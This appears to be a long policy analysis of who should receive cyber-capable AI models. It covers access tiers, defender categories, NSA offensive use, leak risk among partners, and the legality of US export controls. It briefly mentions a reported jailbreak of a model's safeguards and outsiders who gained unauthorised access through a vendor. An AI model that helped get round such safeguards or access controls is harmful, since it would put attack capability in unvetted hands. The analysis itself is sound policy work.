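The developer first measures its model's skill on a scale from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A human expert scores 4. The model's overall score is its highest in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is rated 5. Next, the developer sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source code, and works out which defenders could achieve it. Then it chooses one of three approaches or a mix of them.

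Under the "promote access" approach, the developer spreads the model as widely as it can, perhaps by publishing the weights, cutting the price or helping organisations adopt it. This suits models of modest ability, especially when open-weight models can already do the same things. Many people can experiment and build products, but the developer has little oversight of misuse.

"Manage access" means sorting users into tiers. In the framework's example, the makers of major operating systems get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can have it write a demonstration exploit but not plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the standard safeguards. The developer can admit more people as defenders fix the old flaws. But the developer also takes on a lot of administration, and a badly designed scheme can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations.

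"Deny by default" is for the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state. The developer gives access only to a few thoroughly vetted defenders, or it might keep the model in house and use it to test other organisations' systems for them. Being this strict risks what the framework calls an offensive overhang, in which a hostile state builds or steals such a model while most defenders have nothing comparable. The researchers therefore wanted developers to find a way to help defenders even under this approach.

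OpenAI's tiers are clearly managed access. Glasswing is harder to classify. The framework counts access for a small coalition of major software makers as managed access, but limiting a model to about fifty organisations also resembles denial by default.

### Three kinds of defender

The framework combines two qualities, criticality and maturity, to choose among defenders. Criticality is how much the digital world, or an essential service such as electricity, depends on an organisation. Maturity is how secure the organisation is and how readily it can put AI tools to use. Every defender must also have reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, ways of monitoring how staff use the model, and a record of dealing with incidents.

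Keystone defenders score high on both qualities. Examples include Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and CrowdStrike, as well as government agencies such as CISA, the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. This group overlaps heavily with Glasswing's launch partners, which suggests that Anthropic reasoned in much the same way, whether or not it used the framework.

Low-maturity critical actors are organisations that society can't do without but that would struggle to use a cyber-capable model. Many power companies, for example, run control equipment designed decades ago, keep it on isolated networks and employ few people who know about AI. The framework gives these organisations high priority even though some would fail its minimum standard, so it works through the firms that supply and protect them.

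Force multipliers, such as independent researchers, universities and nonprofit research centres, are less critical themselves but can quickly use a model to help others. They are numerous and scattered, which makes them hard for a developer to supervise. According to the framework, they will probably be among the first to lose access when a model becomes much more capable. That prediction has been fairly accurate. OpenAI still accepts individual researchers, but it reserves its specialised models and the less restricted version of Astra for approved organisations.

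### Matching the model to the work

A defender that qualifies for access may still get a model that doesn't suit its work. Under the framework, a developer would give software companies and security researchers models that are good at finding flaws in code. A national incident-response team, which helps a country's organisations deal with attacks, would benefit more from a model that is good at spotting intruders. If two recipients would use a model equally well, the better choice is the one whose work reaches more organisations, such as a security firm that monitors hundreds of customers' networks.

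The framework reviews five attacks on infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attackers got in through a remote-access system that did not require a second proof of identity. By the researchers' count, three of the five attacks exploited no major software vulnerability, and in the other two, badly configured systems were still the larger problem. Five cases that the researchers picked themselves are weak evidence, but they suggest that a utility might gain more from a fairly ordinary model that finds exposed equipment and missing login checks than from one that discovers zero-days.

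Geopolitics is a small part of this scheme. One of six additional checks on a defender's maturity concerns ties to adversarial countries. An organisation from a country that is neither an American ally nor an adversary could pass it.

### Four applicants

Suppose four applicants ask for a cyber-capable model. The first is a large American cloud company that hosts systems for much of the world's banking industry and employs many foreign engineers. The second is a water utility in Portugal, a NATO member. It serves 400,000 people and has two IT staff. The third is the national incident-response team of a country of 80 million that belongs to no alliance and buys weapons from both the United States and Russia. The team has forty capable analysts and keeps its own systems in good order. The fourth is a Brazilian on a work visa in Chicago who works unpaid, from a single laptop, to maintain image-handling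 code found in most of the world's phones.

| Test | US cloud company | Portuguese water utility | Non-aligned response team | Unpaid maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Authorised purpose | Pass, on its own systems | Pass, on its own systems | Needs permission from each system's owner | Pass, on their own code |
| Own security | Strong | Weak | Good | Weak |
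| People who depend on it | Over a billion | 400,000 | Up to 80 million | Over a billion |
| Nationality, as on 12 June | American staff only | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Government's alignment | Pass | Probably pass | Probably fail | Unclear |

The cloud company does well on everything and is the kind of partner Glasswing began with, but the June order would have shut out its foreign engineers.

The water utility's government is on good terms with Washington, but the utility has little else in its favour. An attack on it would affect 400,000 people, compared with the 100 million that Anthropic estimated for most of its new partners. Anthropic did admit some water organisations in June, so the utility could be admitted too, but the company that makes its control software would have a far stronger claim. Under both OpenAI's action plan and the framework, small utilities would get help through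 intermediaries such as security vendors. However, Daybreak's ordinary terms forbid customers to use their access on behalf of outside clients, so a security firm that wanted to protect the utility this way would have to go through a separate partner programme.

The tests differ most in their results for the response team. It is a better recipient than the utility, judged by its work and its own security, and its work covers up to 200 times as many people. The framework gives national response teams priority for tools that detect intrusions, and would not rule this one out for having no alliance. The team would probably pass OpenAI's identity check too. But it does not obviously belong among anyone's "trusted democratic allies". Its government's dealings with Russia might also count against it under the framework's check on adversarial ties, although they are not the team's own.

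The maintainer's code is on more devices than almost any company's, which favors giving access, but it also has unusually little protecting it, which counts against doing so. In June Anthropic promised to give priority to maintainers of critical open-source software. OpenAI offers selected maintainers conditional access to Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, but an individual application for Daybreak would lead only to Blue. The framework doesn't handle this case very well. By its two measures the maintainer is a critical actor with low maturity, yet its examples of that group are mostly infrastructure operators and their suppliers, and it puts independent open-source researchers among the less critical. On 12 June the maintainer's visa would have meant ineligibility under the order, while an American working on the same code would still have been eligible.

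A selector who required defenders to pass all six tests would admit only the cloud company. Cautious developers and officials who are short of time and want to avoid a scandal will tend to require as many of the tests as possible. That probably explains much of why the first lists favored large American companies, even if no one decided that those companies deserved protection more than other people.

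### Alliance as a stand-in for trust

There are good reasons to prefer allies. Anthropic's staff in San Francisco can't easily judge whether a foreign ministry or power company is careful, but a friendly government can vouch for it. Allied intelligence services already exchange secrets under agreements that set out how to store them and who may see them, as the Five Eyes have done for decades. Allies can also help investigate and punish misuse. If an employee of a British bank sold access to a model, British police would probably help American investigators, and a court might extradite the employee. In a country without arrangements for police cooperation and extradition, American investigators might be unable to pursue the case.

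All of this mainly affects deliberate misuse and what happens after someone discovers it. It does much less to keep thieves out of a badly protected account. Portugal's NATO membership doesn't give its water utilities security teams. An alliance is also a poor guide to whose work would protect the most people, since the maintainer's code runs on the same phones in Lisbon, Jakarta and Chicago.

Washington also uses the word "ally" inconsistently. The clearest example is Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, which the EU joined on 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the group's aim as better coordination among "trusted allies and partners". The next day, the Commerce Department approved its list of trusted recipients for Mythos 5. Chatham House noted that all of them were American. Ten days before the signing, Henna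 Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, had protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

The Europeans had reason to feel insulted, but signing the declaration did little to strengthen their case for access. Experts quoted in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* thought the initiative largely symbolic and Japan's declaration not very specific. Agreeing to cooperate on chips and minerals shows goodwill, but neither that agreement nor Europe's absence from the American list shows whether ENISA can keep a Mythos account safe.

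The White House may have been judging allies by their usefulness rather than their security. In July, Axios described its approach to alliances as transactional, with partners valued for how much they help the United States win the AI race, and predicted that allies would be trusted "only in some cases". If that is right, improving its defences would not get a European agency access any sooner.

### CISA's nine-week wait

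CISA, an American agency that the framework gives as an example of a keystone defender, also had to wait, and neither nationality nor alliance can explain why. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that Anthropic had briefed CISA on Mythos Preview's capabilities without giving it the model, and that the Treasury was still negotiating for access. CISA got full access only around 10 June, nine weeks after the launch (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

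Politics may be one reason CISA had only a small role in the government's response to Mythos. One industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that, according to a source familiar with President Trump's thinking, the name CISA reminds him of Chris Krebs, the former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The agency has lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025.

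Another explanation is that CISA was not equipped to use the model. Its chief AI officer left in 2025 and it had not found a replacement. In the framework's terms, it was a critical defender whose maturity was falling. The two explanations are hard to separate because the president's hostility led to many of the cuts, and Axios could not establish in April whether the turmoil had delayed access. The NSA's experience is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a purely political explanation. The agency got the model despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, perhaps because it had the staff to use the model and a clear idea of what it wanted.

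By early June officials were considering a much larger role for CISA, using Mythos to scan all federal agencies' networks for flaws visible from the internet, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). That would resemble the framework's idea of one capable organisation testing systems for many others, and it would spare each department from qualifying separately. Meanwhile, the departments' technology chiefs were complaining that the White House had told them almost nothing about the model, and some were asking industry contacts instead. About a week after CISA got access, DiMolfetta found that the agency was also still waiting for clear guidance.

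## Can a trusted defender leak the capability or use it to attack?

The NSA, which had Mythos Preview weeks before CISA did, is only partly a defender. It protects American military networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can use a cyber-capable model to attack without betraying the U.S. government's trust. Officials have already described the NSA using Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. Other recipients are more likely to leak the capability, through a dishonest employee or a careless supplier. A group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

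### What the NSA does with Mythos

When Axios reported in April that the NSA had Mythos, it was unclear how the agency was using it. Most other recipients were scanning their own systems. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) said on 1 May that the agency was reportedly looking for flaws in Microsoft software and comparing Mythos with its other tools. That work could serve defence or attack, because the US government and the governments it spies on use many of the same products.

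In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the agency was using the model for offensive operations and could use it to break into networks in China or Iran. The Financial Times relied on "people familiar with the arrangement", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. It is still unclear whether the engineers take part in active operations.

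The fullest account is an August New York Times story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials told the Times that the NSA could use Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was using it to test the US military's own defences and to look for possible weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A recently departed senior official said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". So there is decent evidence that the NSA uses Mythos to search foreign networks for weaknesses, but much thinner evidence that it has used the model to break into any of them.

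None of this seems to violate Anthropic's conditions. By February the company had reduced its demands on the Pentagon to bans on domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, neither of which covers hacking a foreign ministry.

Senator Mark Warner probably misunderstood the NSA's director when he said the director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack their own side's networks to find weak points. The official added that these red teams had since lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

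At least some of the NSA's work therefore ran through Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive programme, and that part was defensive. It is not publicly known whether the foreign work did too. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might keep earlier versions under prior arrangements, which may mean it had a separate deal.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

If the NSA finds a zero-day in widely used software, it can tell the vendor, which protects everyone who installs the patch, or keep the flaw secret for spying, which leaves all users exposed, including Americans. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its current charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

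Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out the steps for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, mostly from the original 2010 charter. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the board, which include the CIA, Homeland Security and the State Department. Those agencies then have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and they vote if they can't agree. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it. If the board chooses secrecy, it reviews the flaw every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting it. The NSA serves as the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy.

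Flaws are exempt from review if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or gets them from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. A flaw that NSA staff found with Mythos would seem to fit neither exemption, so it ought to go before the board. But the process is mostly policy, not law, and any administration can rewrite it.

The government has said it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. In fiscal 2023 it disclosed 39, including ten it had reconsidered from earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It has not published the number it kept, but if the 90% figure held that year, it kept at most about four of the flaws it reviewed. The research organisation RAND found in 2017 that one set of flaws sold to the government generally lasted seven years or more. At four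 a year, the government would hold perhaps thirty, plus whatever the exemptions cover, though this is a rough guess based on the little information that is public.

Cyber-capable models could find more flaws than a process of this size can handle. Risky Bulletin reported that in Glasswing's first six weeks, researchers and partners found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including 6,202 that they rated or suspected to be high or critical in severity. Many will turn out to be minor or false. Still, if the NSA found 1% as many, the board would have about 230 cases, nearly six times the number of flaws it disclosed in 2023. It could hardly debate each one for five days, so the default would matter far more. Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist now at Columbia University, warned in early 2025 that the Trump administration might switch the default from disclosing flaws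 to keeping them secret.

### How an excluded state might read Glasswing

Cybersecurity officials in a country that has no early access and no quarrel with the United States have good reason to welcome most of Glasswing. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, their country gets the patch too, and the NSA loses a way into its systems. The programme may also give the NSA less reason to hoard flaws. If the agency and the vendors run the same model on the same code, they will often find the same flaws, so a flaw the NSA keeps secret may not stay useful for long.

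This reassurance covers only software that Glasswing's members maintain or search. If the country's tax office runs on a program written by a local company, Glasswing's members have little reason to look for flaws in it and report them, but a foreign intelligence agency may have a very good reason to look. The official also cannot see what the equities board decides, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only Americans.

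The NSA's membership in Glasswing does some harm because it gives outsiders grounds to doubt the word "defensive", even though the agency would hack foreign networks without the programme. American officials would surely not accept a Chinese programme as defensive if the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, were using the same model. The excluded official should probably install the patches quickly and otherwise plan as though the NSA can use the model to attack.

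Such an agency can also lose control of the tools it keeps. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a set of top-secret NSA attack tools (Dark Reading, 2017). Other attackers later used some of the agency's leaked tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft has run a smaller version of the head start since 2008. Its Active Protections Program gives security firms details of flaws, usually days before the patches come out, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. Microsoft shares information about flaws, not a tool for finding more.

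Even so, Microsoft has had trouble keeping the details confidential. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement, after attack code resembling Microsoft's own demonstration appeared online. In 2021 it investigated whether a member had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server, because Chinese hackers had stepped up their attacks just before the patch came out.

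The third case involved SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents. Attackers began exploiting it around 7 July 2025, a day before Microsoft released its first patch and after members had received their warnings. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, and Bloomberg reported that the company was looking into a leak from the programme. In August Microsoft stopped giving demonstration attack code to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those firms now get only a written description when the patch comes out.

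Microsoft has not publicly confirmed a leak in the SharePoint case. A researcher had demonstrated a SharePoint attack at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, so the attackers may have had other leads. But the timing is suspicious, and Microsoft evidently thought the risk serious enough to change its rules.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let one program read another's memory. The fixes required work from chipmakers, operating-system developers and cloud companies, and this fairly large group kept the secret for about seven months. The flaws became public in the first days of January 2018, less than a week before the planned announcement.

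The Wall Street Journal then reported that Intel had told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. No evidence emerged that either company had passed the information to Beijing, and Alibaba called the idea baseless.

Intel made its choice because Alibaba ran a very large cloud service on the affected chips and Lenovo sold computers containing them, whereas a government department could not write the fix. But American officials had to consider that the Chinese state might have known about flaws in most of the world's computers when they did not. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided that problem with the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 by telling the US government first.

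### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. They also bar people from giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Few companies can write and test a patch in two days, so the ministry will usually know about a flaw before it is patched. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, found that the ministry shares these flaw reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security.

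In 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program used all over the world, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the code, as is good practice. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

A Chinese company in Glasswing would therefore have trouble keeping the usual promise of secrecy, even if its staff were honest. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows up to four and a half months before a flaw's details are published, but a Chinese phone maker that found a flaw in its own software would have to tell the state within two days. A flaw in a product sold only in China mainly endangers Chinese customers, but the phone maker probably also uses Linux and other shared components, and a flaw in those would endanger people everywhere. The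 US has no equivalent general rule for private companies, and its equities process deals with flaws that the government already knows about.

### Two reported breaches of access to Mythos

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it without permission. They gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and that this helped the group. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

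The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that the activity had spread further, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The harm seems to have been small, but this was luck as much as design, because the group had two weeks in which it could have asked for exploits and still had access when the story came out. That same month, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, described Glasswing as managing misuse by confining the model to "secure partner and vendor environments", but also reported that the outsiders had got in through a vendor.

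The second case is much less certain. Semafor reported that the White House imposed its June order partly because it feared that an entity linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this concern when they discussed the export controls (Duque, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*). A suspected leak would help explain why the order also covered vetted partners, but no public evidence identifies the entity or shows what it did.

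### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

The chance of a leak rises as a developer admits more members. If each member has a chance p of leaking in a year, and leaks are independent of one another, the chance that none of n members leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) put Glasswing's initial membership at roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic announced about 150 more in June, which makes about 200, the figure used in the table. Defense One, however, gives roughly 150 as the total after the expansion. With 150 members, a 1% risk of a leak from each would mean a 78% chance of at least one leak.

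| Chance that one member leaks in a year | At least one leak among 50 members | At least one leak among 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 92.3% | Over 99.99% |

Nobody knows the true value of p, but Microsoft's programme gives a crude estimate. It had around 80 members in 2021, and if that was typical of its first 17 years, it accumulated about 1,360 member-years. It had one confirmed and two suspected leaks in that time, or about 0.2% per member per year. The rate would be higher if some leaks went undetected, and a model that finds new flaws is a more tempting target than advance notice of a patch. Glasswing had a breach on its first day, which is only one case but suggests 0.2% is too low.

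A head start lasts less than a year. If each member has a 1% annual risk of leaking, the chance of at least one leak over six months is about 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. To keep that chance below 10% for a full year, each member's annual risk would have to be below about 0.053% in a group of 200, or 0.21% in a group of 50.

The formula assumes that all members are equally careful, but they aren't. If 199 members each have a 0.1% risk and one has a 20% risk, the chance of a leak is about 34%, against 18% if all 200 were at 0.1%. Removing the worst member would help more than removing dozens of good ones. The formula also counts organisations rather than the people who could leak, and a partner that gives accounts to 5,000 engineers is riskier than one that gives them to five. On misuse, Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, similarly said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider,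 2026) that whatever 10 or 1,000 testers can learn about a model, it is "an entirely different beast" once many more people can use it.

The assumption that members leak independently is also doubtful, because they share cloud services, contractors and login software, and a single break-in could expose many of them at once. For a given p, this clustering makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the table shows. If all 200 members could leak only through one shared supplier, and a breach there would expose all of them, the chance of at least one leak would be p.

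Remote access limits the damage from a leak. Glasswing's members can use the model without holding its weights. Only Anthropic and perhaps the three cloud companies that offer the model hold those. If each holder had a 1% risk of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of a loss that year would be about 4% with four holders, compared with 87% if all 200 members held them. An intruder who steals a member's account can use the model only until someone closes the account. The damage therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices, and in April outsiders had access for two weeks.

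## Who has the authority to draw up the list, and is it legitimate?

When Glasswing began, Anthropic decided who could join and whose account to close. It needed no special authority to do so, because a company can generally choose its customers. Over the summer, the US government increasingly took over these decisions, first through an export order against Anthropic and then through a review system that it calls voluntary but whose rules it has not made public. The export order had a weak legal basis, and the only known lawsuit challenging it ended without a ruling.

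### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic in a letter to apply for a licence, until further notice, before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times.

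An is-informed letter like this one takes effect at once, because the Commerce Department does not have to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule. This letter, by contrast, applied to an online service and covered everyone in the world except American citizens and permanent residents.

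Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Lutnick wrote that the models could reach such services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story carried by iTnews. He did not explain why he thought so or what the services would do with the models.

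### Why lawyers doubt the order

Export law covers sending an item abroad or giving it to a foreigner. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only an answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that this kind of remote use of software is not an export, provided no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown noted that the opinions were still on the department's website at the end of June. Many members of Congress evidently read the law the same way, since the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote access.

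The rules for foreigners inside the United States don't help the department much either. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Someone prompting Fable 5 gets less than that, since they never see the model's code or weights.

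The military-intelligence ground, Section 744.22, applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also barred Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported skill at attacking gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

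The first ground also raises a procedural question. In a letter of 18 June, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked whether the department had followed the act's process of interagency review and public notice before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. The order came only three days after the models' release, which left little time for public notice, though the department might say that interim controls exist for emergencies.

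### The best case for the government

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case. He wrote before the letter's text was public, so he had to infer which powers the department was probably using. He found that the weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to fix the problem.

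His more ambitious theory is that some of what the model writes could be subject to export controls. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 writes an exploit for someone in Moscow, the exploit might count as technology, and sending it to Moscow would clearly be an export. To justify banning all foreign users from the model, Rozenshtein thinks the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous outputs.

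The dispute over the jailbreak therefore mattered legally. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a serious way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the company had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. If he was right, and Anthropic could not tell which users were in Russia or working for it, a broad ban may have been the only quick way to keep exploits from the countries in section 744.22. This argument largely fails if the jailbreak was minor, as Anthropic still believed.

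The department could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough access lets a rival copy the model's abilities, giving access resembles transferring technology. The Harvard essay counters that sharing object code, the compiled form of a program, has not counted as a release merely because someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

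A court would probably have upheld a narrower order covering the weights and perhaps exploits sent to the listed countries. The actual order would have been hard to defend because it controlled all use of two models, and Lutnick did not say which controlled items they would help anyone develop. Sanctions law reaches some cloud services, but it would probably not have justified the order, since Congress has barred the president from using that law to restrict "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well qualify.

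### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 to build and run its legal software, sued the US government on 23 June. It had employees in Canada and said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

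A week later the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge has ruled on that question, so the department can threaten to use the same power again. A developer has to take that threat seriously even if its lawyers expect to win, because a court case could easily take longer than the product stays competitive.

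### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that set up a more regular system. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) instructs several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, then decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model", but the order does not specify the score required.

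The agencies also had to design a framework that let developers ask whether a model they were building would be covered. Developers could also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners, who would use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

The White House reportedly shortened this preview from 90 days to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House. Thirty days is still substantial when open-weight models follow closed ones by four to seven months. If the preview delays release to partners but doesn't delay attackers, it uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the partners' head start. Government defenders have the model during that month, but a power company outside the government does not.

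The order has no rule for allies. The infrastructure it mentions in connection with trusted partners does not have to be American, so officials could include a Portuguese water utility, but nothing requires them to consider one. By contrast, the order elsewhere directs agencies to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

On paper, companies can decline to take part. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Section 5(c) says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a hospital left off the list can't sue on the ground that officials failed to follow the order. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a further weakness, which is that the government may never see a major developer's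 model if that developer declines to participate. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless treats the voluntary order as significant, with its classified test and government-managed review.

### The unpublished August framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details.

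People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner.

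The framework leaves out open models. This makes some practical sense, because nobody can choose the recipients of a model that anyone can download. But a developer that dislikes the review can avoid it by publishing the weights, which is a much riskier way to release a cyber-capable model.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act to force disclosure of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

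### Gold Eagle and the approval of partner lists

The June order also called for a clearinghouse, a central body through which companies and agencies could coordinate their searches for flaws, check their findings and get patches distributed in order of urgency. On 14 July the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security launched it as Gold Eagle without a new law authorising it, according to a records request by Protect Democracy (2026). This coordination is useful because, without it, 200 organisations searching the same open-source library could each send its volunteers the same report.

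Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was also dictating which companies and other bodies got the newest models. According to The Next Web's summary of CNBC's reporting, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval, which Gold Eagle would handle. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

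The official may have been correct in the narrow sense that no law required a company to submit its list. But the White House had been trying to influence access for months. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend the Mythos preview to another 70 organisations, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The export order and the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 followed in June. After that, a company would be unlikely to treat a request about its partners as optional. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, makes a similar point about the June events, observing that the government can also compel what companies now offer voluntarily.

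Still, the White House did not always prevail. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed, although the two may have reached an agreement in the meantime. CNBC's account of the government's later control over the lists relies on two unnamed people, and the public does not know how many names officials have added or removed. The evidence suggests that the government strongly influences the lists and probably has a veto when it cares enough to use one.

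### Criteria and reasons

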